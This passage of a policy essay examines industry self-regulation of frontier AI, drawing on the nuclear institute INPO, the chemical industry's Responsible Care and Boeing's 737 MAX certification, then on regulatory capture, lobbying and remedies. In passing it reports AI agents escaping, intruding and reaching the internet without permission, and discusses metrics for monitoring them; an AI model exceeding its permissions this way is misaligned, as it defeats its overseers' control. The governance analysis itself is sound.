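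Institutions with a record of working in the public interest would carry out the evaluations. One possible pairing is RAND, a research institute with decades of experience with classified work, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit that defends civil rights. They would work alongside evaluators in government, universities and other non-profits.

This would put industry's money where it does the least harm, because a company that pays for shared testing equipment gains much less influence than one that pays for the standard it has to meet. It might also ease the constitutional problem, since a private group that only measures a model isn't exercising much public power, so long as a government agency decides what to do with the result. But Nguyen and colleagues don't say who would stop a release, and if no one had that power, their evaluators would be in much the same position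 as METR is now.

Their plan also has drawbacks that Thomas's avoids. Three organisations would take longer to respond to a new danger than one, especially if the standard-writers had to wait for the equipment-builders. No institution has yet evaluated frontier models at the necessary scale. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this and would have the evaluators say openly that early results are provisional. Under their plan, certification would also cover a company's processes and continuous monitoring instead of one version of a model.

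Funding the standard-writers would be the hardest part. If the money can't come from AI companies, it has to come from governments, charities or some other neutral source. The United States currently gives its AI testing centre $10 million a year. Thomas's levy on computing power might be a workable compromise if Congress fixed the rate and sent the money to the standard-writers automatically. Industry would still pay, but a company couldn't threaten to withhold its share over a rule it disliked.

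## What self-policing achieved in other industries

FINRA polices an industry whose failures mostly cost people money. Three other American arrangements addressed physical dangers, with very different results. Nuclear operators founded an institute to inspect their plants, chemical manufacturers adopted a shared code of conduct, and the aviation regulator let Boeing's own engineers check Boeing's aircraft.

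### The nuclear industry's institute

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December, the companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit, to set high standards and check whether plants met them. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) quotes INPO's founding chairman, citing Joseph Rees's history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994): "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." Public anger after another accident could threaten every plant in the country, including the well-run ones.

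After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, a national commission considered whether oil companies should copy the nuclear industry. Its chapter *Changing Business as Usual* (2011) gives one of the clearest descriptions of how INPO worked at the time.

INPO inspected each of the 66 nuclear sites every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants just for that inspection. Each team studied the site's data for two weeks, spent two weeks at the site, and took another week or two to write its report. The teams avoided checklists because they didn't want plants to aim only to tick boxes.

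INPO then graded the site from 1 (best) to 5. At an annual conference, its president took the chief executives of all 26 companies into a private room and showed them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant the plant had to shut down, though no site had received one since the late 1980s. INPO kept the grades from the public, and at the dinner for the other conference attendees it named only the plants with a 1.

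The grades also affected insurance premiums, because the plants' owners insured their property through a jointly owned insurer that could see the grades and charged better plants less. A company that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight elsewhere, and none had ever tried.

INPO could hire good inspectors because it matched industry salaries. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, or nearly $1 million for each of the country's 104 reactors. It took time to gain authority. According to slides published by the think tank CSIS, some members challenged INPO in its first five years, and senior executives responded with a review that strengthened it.

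### Peach Bottom and the question of credit

INPO's best-known success was at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant owned by Philadelphia Electric, where some employees were sleeping on the job. In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found "clear evidence of declining performance" and described the problems as longstanding, according to a chronology by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. INPO sent more inspectors and a series of letters expressing concern.

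In March 1987 the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), ordered the plant to shut down. Philadelphia Electric submitted a restart plan, but an industry panel convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

This is good evidence that peers can put great pressure on a company's managers, but weaker evidence that they can do so without a government. INPO had known about the problems for more than two years when the NRC closed the plant. The NRC had also noticed trouble there, and proposed a $30,000 fine six months before INPO's damning inspection. Neither the fine nor INPO's letters fixed the plant, but the shutdown made it very expensive for Philadelphia Electric to ignore its peers.

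Nuclear safety improved a lot over INPO's first three decades. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer, and what the oil spill commission calls collective radiation accident rates fell to a sixth of their 1980s level. It's hard to say how much of this INPO caused, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and operators gained experience. Every operator had joined INPO, so researchers had no non-members for comparison.

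The blogger Devanney gives INPO most of the credit, arguing that its inspectors were experienced plant operators who knew where to look, while the NRC's were "paperwork pushers". He also stresses the Price-Anderson Act, which makes every reactor operator share the cost if an accident at any plant exceeds that plant's own insurance. But Congress wrote that act, so the government played an important part even in his account.

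Rees judged the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) highly successful, but called the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) reports that INPO had twice shown the NRC INPO's assessment of a troublesome plant. A member that resisted its peers therefore had to consider what INPO might tell the NRC.

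Electricity companies did much worse at policing themselves when they had no strong government regulator behind them. They opposed government rules for coal ash, the toxic waste from coal-fired power stations, and offered a voluntary plan instead. The Environmental Protection Agency held off on regulating. In December 2008 a dam owned by the Tennessee Valley Authority collapsed in Tennessee and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The Authority, a federally owned utility, also ran nuclear reactors inspected by the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), so it was in a strict scheme and a weak one at the same time. The organisation's character therefore can't explain much of the difference, though part of it may be that coal ash is less frightening than a meltdown.

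The oil spill commission found a similar failure in finance. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The agency's chairman ended the programme in 2008, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed".

Even INPO and the NRC together can miss a serious problem. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten almost all the way through part of the reactor's lid. Neither organisation had caught the damage, which had taken years to develop. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused both of inspecting some plants too gently and asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

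### Responsible Care

The chemical industry also began policing itself after a disaster. In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990, 58% of Americans had an unfavourable view of the chemical industry, up from 40% a decade earlier. In 1989 the main American trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care, which had begun in Canada, and made it a condition of membership.

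Responsible Care had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but no pollution limits. Each company chose its own targets. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less paper in its offices. Each company also assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but by 2000 it had never done so.

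Many chemical companies never joined, so researchers could compare members with non-members. King and Lenox used pollution data that American factories must report to the government. They looked at 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996, in four steps:

1. They weighted each chemical by how toxic it was, so that a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol.
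2. They predicted how much pollution each facility would release, given its size and what it made.
3. They compared the facility's actual pollution with that prediction.
4. They tracked whether members of Responsible Care improved faster than other companies.

Members were dirtier than similar companies when the programme began, and they then improved more slowly. The second result is less certain. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, partly because few companies joined or left during the period. But none of their tests showed that membership helped.

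The industry's total emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the same years. A typical member could therefore have truthfully advertised a large improvement, although the programme probably caused none of it. An AI company's report that its models have become safer has the same problem, because readers can't tell what would have happened without the company's safety framework.

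Companies chose whether to join, which makes it hard to compare members with non-members. If companies with the hardest pollution problems joined to get help, members would look bad even if the programme worked. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data on 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. They looked for influences on a company's decision to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying.

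An earlier draft, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives an example. If officials in New Jersey press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there, meeting the Responsible Care codes costs Dow less, so the whole company is more likely to join. A Dow plant in Louisiana would then enter the programme for reasons unrelated to pollution there. By comparing plants on the basis of this kind of outside push, the researchers got closer to an experiment. The method assumes that Dow doesn't use what it learns in New Jersey to clean up the Louisiana plant, which is debatable.

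They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average. Pollution across the plants in the study was falling by about 4% a year, so this increase would cancel three to four years of progress. The size of the increase is uncertain, since the earlier draft, with a somewhat smaller sample, mostly found no difference. In both versions, as in King and Lenox's work, Responsible Care didn't reduce pollution.

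Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, seems to have done better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69% reduction. Another method gave an estimate of only 0.66, so the true benefit could be much smaller.

A plausible explanation is that companies wanted fewer accidents anyway. An explosion kills a company's workers and stops its production, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours. Shared advice can help a company do what is already in its interest. For frontier AI, this suggests that voluntary cooperation will work better against theft of model weights than against risks that fall mainly on outsiders.

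Responsible Care also helped the industry's reputation. Barnett and King studied how an accident at one chemical company affected the share prices of others. The damage to other companies grew after Bhopal and shrank after Responsible Care began. This was good for shareholders, but it weakened the original reason for self-policing, because companies had less to fear from a careless rival.

### What outside certification changed

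The obvious remedy for the weaknesses of self-policing was outside verification. In 2002 the chemical industry answered criticism based on Lenox's research by pointing to a new management system and a security programme with outside verification (Duke Chronicle, 2002). From 2005 Responsible Care required every member to obtain third-party certification.

Certification made little measurable difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with other companies before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect. Accidents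 are rare enough that the study could have missed a modest benefit.

The certifiers mainly checked whether a company had a proper management system and followed it. The company still set its own pollution targets, and it hired the certifier, just as factories hired their own auditors under the old system in Gujarat. Under the White House Accord, each signatory will similarly hire an outside auditor while keeping its own safety standards. The chemical industry's experience is a reason to expect fairly little from that auditor unless someone outside the company also sets the standards.

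### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

Aircraft makers can't sell a new design in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves it, but the FAA lets them do many of the checks themselves. According to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*, these include safety checks that a company would otherwise have asked the FAA to do. At Boeing, the engineers who do these checks act on the FAA's behalf, but the company pays them and manages their careers. In 2009 Boeing also began selecting them, which the FAA had previously done.

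The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Both times, new flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because of a bad reading from a single sensor.

Several investigations looked at why the checks had failed. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had withheld key information about MCAS from the FAA, in a review covered by Claims Journal (2020). A second review by the DOT Office of Inspector General, published in February 2021, concluded that Boeing's arrangements didn't give its delegated engineers enough independence. The FAA's engineers were also struggling to both approve Boeing's designs and supervise the people who checked them.

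In its preliminary findings, the House Transportation Committee (2020) described the delegated engineers' conflicts of interest as "inherent". Six months later, its Democratic staff went further in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), blaming the FAA's "grossly insufficient oversight" on regulatory capture. The staff also noted that Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the approval had complied with the rules. If so, an aircraft that had passed its official checks crashed twice in less than five months. A certificate for an AI model would deserve similar caution, since it can't be more reliable than the tests behind it.

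Engineers who did the FAA's work were under pressure, and so were other Boeing employees. Whistleblowers told the Senate Commerce Committee that production staff on the 737 MAX faced "relentless" schedule pressure, and that managers had not listened to specialist engineers during certification. These accounts resemble those of the two OpenAI employees whose warnings about monitoring were given lower priority than a release date.

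Congress responded in December 2020 by giving the FAA the power to approve the delegated engineers individually and making it illegal for supervisors to interfere with their work. But in a 2024 audit of Boeing's production, the inspector general found that the FAA's efforts to deal with allegations of undue pressure were still "not effective", according to AIN's *DOT IG* (2024). The DOT Office of Inspector General (2024) made 16 recommendations for improving the FAA's oversight of production.

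Delegating safety checks to industry does not always fail. American airliners became extremely safe during decades when manufacturers' engineers did much of the checking. With the 737 MAX, the link between Boeing's engineers and the government failed. The FAA could have refused to approve the plane, but it relied on Boeing for the information that would have justified refusing.

The licensed safety officers that Thomas proposes for AI companies would be in much the same position as Boeing's delegated engineers. The body that licensed them would therefore need its own access to the models and a say in who gets the job.

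### What separated success from failure

INPO, the nuclear institute, has the best record of the three, although its members might have achieved some of that record without it. Its circumstances also differed from those of the other two in several ways.

| Condition | Nuclear institute | Responsible Care | Boeing's delegated engineers | Frontier AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member's accident hurts the rest | Strongly | Somewhat, and less once the programme existed | Little, since Boeing bore most of the damage | Somewhat, but rivals may also gain |
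| Members are few and visible | 26 companies with 66 fixed sites | More than 100 companies | One company | A handful of companies, with much hidden work |
| Outsiders can measure performance | Yes, though the grades were secret | Yes for pollution, but the codes set no targets | Partly, through detailed rules | Only for some risks |
| Breaking the rules has a real cost | Higher premiums, lost jobs and shutdown | Almost none | The FAA could withhold approval | Mostly bad publicity |
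| A government can step in | Yes, and it had its own inspectors | Yes, but it didn't enforce the codes | Yes, but it lacked key information | Yes, but without clear rules or enough staff |

Three cases are too few to establish which condition matters most, especially since INPO had all five. They do suggest that one condition alone isn't enough. Responsible Care began with a badly damaged shared reputation, and the FAA had ample legal power.

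Frontier developers share some of the damage from each other's accidents. Australia's plans for compulsory rules followed an intrusion by an OpenAI agent, but the rules would also cover OpenAI's rivals. However, a government can punish one company alone, as happened in June 2026 when export controls took only Anthropic's models off the market.

AI companies face much more competition than nuclear operators did. King and Lenox note that government regulation had reduced competition in nuclear power. Many utilities had a local monopoly, so they couldn't take customers from a neighbour whose reactor had failed. A business that loses confidence in ChatGPT can switch to Claude the same day. AI companies also have enormous bills. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic agreed to buy up to $517 billion of computing power in the 11 months to August 2026. A company with commitments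 like that needs to keep selling, and may find it hard to help a rival recover.

Self-policing in AI would benefit from having few members. Six companies signed the Accord, compared with the 26 in INPO's private meetings. But INPO included every operator of an American nuclear plant, whereas an American AI body would not cover developers in China. A company can also run a risky AI test without outsiders noticing, while a reactor stays where it was built.

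AI safety is harder to measure, but some measures are possible. Nuclear operators count emergency shutdowns and track workers' exposure to radiation, among other things. AI companies could track how often an agent gets onto the internet without permission, what share of test runs they monitor, and how many minutes they take to stop a run that goes wrong. OpenAI has already published its stopping time for the escape in September. These figures would be strong evidence of how well a company controls its agents, but much weaker evidence of whether its next model will try to deceive it.

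Outsiders would also need to see the data. King and Lenox could evaluate Responsible Care only because the law made factories report their emissions, and they doubted that similar studies were possible in many other industries. No comparable public record exists for AI. A compulsory register of AI incidents, in a standard format, might therefore be more useful at first than another certification scheme. The reports would need careful interpretation, because a company that monitored its models well would find more incidents than one that didn't.

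The industry's current plans are weakest on sanctions. The planned Standards Authority could expel members, but the chemical association had the same power and its members knew it didn't use it. Insurance would be a better model. If a law made frontier developers share the cost of each other's worst accidents, they would have a reason to inspect one another and to charge careless members more. INPO shows that this can work, but also that Congress would need to act first.

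The US government has shown that it can block an AI model, so industry self-policing has a backstop. But the government has no corps of AI inspectors like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations was only the private half of nuclear oversight, and it dealt with machines that engineers had understood for decades, yet its 2010 budget was about ten times what the Commerce Department's AI testing centre has now.

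### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Many researchers have used nuclear history to think about AI. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that do so and collects the main objections:

- AI is a general-purpose technology that people use across the economy, while nuclear weapons have one narrow purpose.
- Software is much harder to detect than nuclear material.
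- Private companies lead AI research.
- Experts disagree more about how dangerous AI is.
- AI develops quickly and unpredictably.

Several of these objections are about bombs and arms treaties, so they apply less to INPO, which private companies set up to inspect civilian power stations. The objections about the difficulty of detection and the speed of change still apply.

The oil spill commission's doubts about copying INPO are more relevant. Unlike nuclear plants, which stayed in one place and used a small number of well-known designs, oil companies moved between sites, used varied technology and had trade secrets to protect. Michael Bromwich, who then led the federal offshore drilling regulator, warned that inspections might reveal information companies wouldn't want competitors to see.

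Frontier AI looks more like oil in these respects. INPO relied on engineers from one company inspecting another's plant and taking good ideas home. If Google's engineers inspected OpenAI's training runs, the ideas they took home could be worth billions of dollars. Outside evaluators would have to do the inspections instead, and there aren't many of them. INPO's timetable wouldn't suit AI either, because a team that inspected a laboratory every two years would miss several generations of models.

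INPO also had an easier question to answer. It judged how well people ran reactors whose designs the government had already approved, whereas the main question about a new AI model is often whether anyone should run it at all.

In 2011, oil companies set up a safety body, the Center for Offshore Safety. They put it inside the American Petroleum Institute, their main lobbying group, although the national commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill had advised against this. The commission thought a group with a record of fighting safety rules couldn't credibly enforce them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could avoid this mistake by keeping their Standards Authority separate from the people who lobby for them.

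Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear technology is useful even where the comparison fails, because it shows which policies won't transfer. Some smaller parts of INPO probably would. Rosenbacke and colleagues examined fifty older control mechanisms, such as the football referee and the second signature, and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. Their examples all caught on, so they don't show how often a rule that starts this way fails to spread.

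A simple first step for AI would be to copy INPO's private meeting. An evaluator could grade every frontier developer on the same scale, then show all the grades to all the chief executives at once. This would need no new law, and the grades could leave out trade secrets. The hard part would be finding an evaluator with enough access to every company, though METR has come fairly close.

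## How companies can bend the oversight they are under

AI companies have a reason to influence anyone with real power over them, whether an evaluator, an industry body or a government agency. Much of the theory about this starts from the economist George Stigler's article *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Stigler argued that a small group with a lot at stake organises better than a large public whose members each have little at stake. One of his examples was the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s. He tried to explain the limits by the relative strength of farmers, who used trucks, and railways, which competed with trucks.

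Suppose a weak AI rule saves five companies $200 million each and costs each of 250 million people $8. The companies gain $1 billion and the public loses $2 billion, so the rule is bad overall. But each company could spend $50 million lobbying for it and still gain $150 million, while hardly anyone would write a letter to save $8.

Stigler was mostly interested in established companies that use regulation to keep out competitors. Later researchers also looked at companies that weaken the rules, and at influence that doesn't depend on money. Such influence can distort a rule even when everyone acts in good faith. Officials may come to see problems as the industry does because they share backgrounds and social circles with people in it. They may also rely on the industry for their facts, which *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) treats as a particular danger in AI.

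*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as a policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. The definition therefore excludes lobbying that leads to a law that serves the public interest, as well as bad laws that officials made without industry influence.

### What policy experts saw in 2024

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024. They spoke to a current and a former congressional staffer, five researchers, and people from ten think tanks, foundations and advocacy groups in the United States and Europe. None of the interviewees worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The table shows the channels of influence the interviewees most often considered important.

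| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | What the experts described |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Companies steer officials towards some risks and away from others, or offer their own policies as a model for the law |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Influence on academics | 10 | Companies fund research centres and supply computing power that universities can't afford |
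| Managing information | 9 | Companies withhold details of their models and publicise flattering examples |
| Status | 7 | Officials defer to engineers and enjoy the company of famous executives |
| Influence on the media | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |

The top row covers safety frameworks like Anthropic's and the 2023 White House commitments, which some of the experts thought had set the terms for later regulation. It also covers attempts to keep the debate technical. The former congressional staffer compared such a debate to arguing with the military about its own statistics, which the military knows far better and can always produce more of.

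These numbers show how many experts thought a channel mattered, which is little evidence of how well it works. Wei and colleagues also gave the experts a list of channels to consider, which may have prompted some answers. Still, the experts weren't simply hostile to the industry. Most didn't think companies had captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence companies had. Most feared rules that were too weak, or no rules at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation against their competitors.

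### Lobbying, elections and jobs

Experts in only four of the interviews named donations and gifts as an important channel. The experts would probably rank this channel higher now. Two political networks funded largely by the AI industry together spent at least $117 million on the 2026 congressional elections, according to figures in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026).

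One network, Leading the Future, favours light federal regulation and spent at least $54 million. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) lists OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Benjamin Horowitz among the network's donors. The other, Public First, wants stricter rules and spent more than $63 million. Its political action committee had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants only the federal government to regulate AI, while Anthropic also supports state laws.

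It's hard to tell how much the spending affected the results. Of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed, 41 won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17, but many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. The two groups' most expensive direct contest was the New York primary of Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law. Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and he lost. Two of Public First's winners, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, also wrote major state AI laws.

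Lobbying costs companies much less than funding political committees. According to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million. A watchdog group put the combined total higher, at $7.5 million, and calculated that it had risen 61% in a year. Anthropic had spent another $3.53 million in the first half of the year, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), which brings its nine-month total to about $5.6 million, roughly a seventh of what it gave Public First's committee.

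Some of the money spent on the elections clearly supported regulation, although the head of one campaign group, quoted by Infobae, said all the money was on the side of no regulation. California's SB 53, the kind of law Anthropic supports, would be a poor way to keep out newcomers because it puts its heaviest duties on companies with revenue above $500 million. This weakens the suspicion, which a follower of Stigler might hold, that Anthropic pays for stricter rules to burden its competitors. The division between the companies also makes it harder for the industry to get what it wants, though both networks want AI to flourish and neither represents people who want much less of it.

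Movement of staff between companies and government is the hardest channel to measure. One of the experts recalled that a senior aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had left for Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption in the EU's AI Act that would have helped it.

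In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) found 10 prominent cases, six of them in the United States, in 100 news articles. In four of the 10, an official still owned part of a company while in office. A large caveat is that six of the cases came from 25 articles that experts had collected because they were about capture, while the other four came from 75 Reuters articles chosen more systematically. Journalists also tend to report on famous people, so a mid-level official who drafts a technical rule and then joins a laboratory may go unreported.

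Birhane and colleagues recorded 249 instances of capture in 100 articles, using a list of 27 mechanisms. Two people read each article. At first they agreed exactly on only 21 articles, and they settled their differences by discussion. The list includes breaking copyright or privacy law, which is often wrong but isn't what most people mean by capture. The study is useful as a catalogue of tactics, but Birhane and colleagues say they weren't trying to measure how much capture there is.

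### Too weak for the leaders, too heavy for newcomers

Companies that help write a safety rule can profit by asking for requirements they already meet, so that complying costs them nothing, or for expensive ones that smaller competitors can't afford. Tightening the rule to fix the first problem makes the second worse, and loosening it does the opposite.

The former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law. These companies would avoid new costs while their competitors paid to catch up. Such a law would give the public no extra safety from the largest developers, whose models are usually the most capable, and would leave fewer companies to choose from.

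In September 2026 Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but questioned "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting", as quoted by Taha in *AI Safety Fears Rise As OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Work On Self-Regulatory Body*. Karadeglia and Lord (2026), in *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*, report that he also considered Amodei's request for looser antitrust rules a red flag. Gomez wants the public and governments to find solutions in consultation with industry.

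Thomas had answered a similar objection in April. Training a frontier model already costs billions of dollars in computing power, he argued, so the cost of complying with safety rules is "not a meaningful moat". Whether this is true depends on who has to comply. Suppose compliance costs $30 million a year:

- For a developer that spends $3 billion a year on computing, this adds 1%.
- For a company that spends $60 million, it adds 50%.

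Thomas is therefore right as long as the rules apply only to companies like the first. He wants membership criteria that cover the frontier laboratories without keeping out newcomers. But as computing gets cheaper, a fixed computing threshold will gradually cover smaller companies unless someone raises it. The established companies would have little reason to ask for an increase.

Gomez's case is stronger on matters other than cost. A newcomer could afford every test and still lose if its competitors controlled the order of testing, learned about its new model from the results, or decided which auditors were acceptable. The word "cartel" fits best if the leading companies get an antitrust exemption and agree on how fast to develop AI. Such an agreement might make everyone safer, but it would also restrict output, as cartels do, and its members could choose a pace that kept them ahead.

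His charge was premature, because the planned Standards Authority had published no rules, and Cohere competes with the companies he accused. But it was a reasonable warning, because if governments start buying only from certified companies, Cohere might have to meet standards that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic wrote without it.

For the largest models, weak rules currently look like a greater danger than rules that keep out competitors. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for regulation to keep out competitors in recent decades. One expert told Wei and colleagues in 2024 that AI companies weren't trying to keep competitors out this way because they hadn't yet turned their models into successful businesses. That could change now that they have customers to lose.

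### Whether self-regulation delays the law

An industry body could weaken oversight just by existing, if it persuades legislators that they no longer need to act. Tom Wheeler, a former regulator who thinks company-led schemes give governments "cover", has developed this criticism in several articles for the Brookings Institution. *With AI we need both competition and safety*, which he co-wrote in 2024, calls for enforceable standards that apply to every company, because otherwise companies that cut corners will gain at society's expense. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026), Wheeler wants to ensure that laboratories' decisions serve the public interest. *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), which he wrote after the White House Accord, objects that companies were still free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

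Starting around 2018, Meta set up schemes to oversee its own behaviour. In *Slippery slop*, Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, writes that in practice these schemes seemed designed more to forestall government scrutiny. Almost a decade later, jury trials revealed that Meta had concealed evidence that its products seriously harmed young people. In *What Amodei's call for an AI pause gets wrong*, Gabriela Ramos, a former senior official at UNESCO, suspects a similar motive in AI. She notes that Amodei made his proposals just as pressure for regulation was growing in Congress and among the public.

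The opposite view is that an industry body builds the rules and expertise that a law can later adopt. CEPA's *A high voltage vision to regulate AI* argues that a self-regulatory model might get through Congress when a government regulator with its own standards could not. The history of stockbroking gives this some support. The brokers' association that became FINRA registered with the government in 1939, and Congress didn't generally require brokers to join such a body until 1983, according to the Washington Examiner. A voluntary scheme can therefore become compulsory, but for AI this would have to happen in far less than 44 years.

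AI companies began publishing safety frameworks in 2023, and about two years later California's SB 53 required large developers to have one. The voluntary practice gave legislators something concrete to write into law. It also helps explain why each company still chooses its own thresholds, which is the law's main weakness. Self-regulation probably made the law easier to pass but also weaker, so supporters and critics of self-regulation can both cite this case.

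There is little evidence that self-regulation has blocked an AI law. The White House backed away from a public-private regulator after the heads of Meta and Nvidia opposed it, and the planned industry body may only have made that retreat easier to defend. In Australia, the government announced compulsory rules six weeks after the Accord, so it evidently wasn't satisfied with the companies' promises.

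An adviser to INPO, the nuclear industry's institute, argues in the Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026) that industries police themselves partly because they know the government might impose something worse, and that the American government may have lost the ability to intervene credibly in AI. That seems too pessimistic, given that the government had forced Anthropic to switch off two models in June. But a single unpredictable intervention is a poor substitute for a law that companies expect on a particular date.

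The Washington Examiner article, by an executive at a lobbying firm, proposes that any compulsory self-regulatory scheme expire after five years unless Congress votes to renew it. The industry body would have to show that it had improved security without becoming a cartel, and legislators would be forced to look at the evidence. But companies that disliked the rules could get rid of them by lobbying Congress to do nothing. It would be safer to transfer the industry body's powers to a government agency if Congress failed to act, so that the companies would lose their say in the rules.

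### Remedies

The usual first remedy is to give people from outside the industry most of the seats on the board. This stops companies from winning votes on their own, as long as the outsiders stay independent. It does less to limit the channels of influence that the experts in Wei and colleagues' study mentioned most. Public members who meet six times a year may still depend on the companies to tell them which risks matter and which tests are feasible. They would need their own technical staff, with the right to see the companies' data. Many of the experts thought that influence through status and shared outlook was nearly impossible to fix directly, though choosing members from different backgrounds might help.

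Neutral funding, such as a levy or public money, removes the threat that a company will stop paying. Wei and colleagues would extend it to universities, think tanks and auditors. Otherwise, a neutrally funded regulator may still take advice from people whose research the industry pays for. One expert recalled asking a small group of strong critics of corporate influence at a conference how many had ever been affiliated with Google DeepMind, and a large share had. Such ties don't make someone biased, but they do show how difficult it would be to find experts with no connection to the companies. Public money is also politically vulnerable, since the companies can lobby the legislators who set the budget.

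Under published rule-making, a regulator has to release a draft, accept comments from anyone, and explain its final decision. Thomas thinks this would be better than today's private lobbying, partly because new companies and their investors could object to an anticompetitive rule before it took effect. That is probably right, but the evidence on who benefits from comments is discouraging. *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, looked at more than 30 American federal rules and almost 1,700 comments. Agencies tended to change their rules as businesses asked, but didn't seem to do so for other groups. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), which studies public comments on AI, cites this work.

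Comments may also arrive too late. A European think-tank executive told Wei and colleagues that the most important stage comes before a draft exists, when officials decide what the law is about, and that powerful companies can be most involved then. Disclosing officials' meetings with lobbyists would cover that stage, but another European expert expected it to help only slightly. A regulator could do more by inviting other groups to take part before it starts writing.

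Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a much stronger role for such groups in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They would give a public-interest group three rights:

- to see all the information the regulator sees
- to take part when the regulator and a company negotiate
- to sue or prosecute under the same law if the regulator doesn't.

This deals with capture more directly than the other remedies. A regulator that wanted to go easy on a company would have to do it in front of someone who could take the case to court. If a company tried to settle a dispute about a dangerous model in private talks, for example, a group with these rights would be present. It could also have read all 61 pages of the report that outside evaluators gave OpenAI on its monitoring, while the public got only a summary.

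A company could try to capture the group too. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed letting groups compete for the role, so that a tougher group could replace one that had become lenient. That works less well in AI, where few groups have the necessary skills and the industry funds some of them. Public First, for example, would be a poor choice because Anthropic is its largest known backer. Some test results would also be too dangerous to share widely, so the group's staff would need security clearances.

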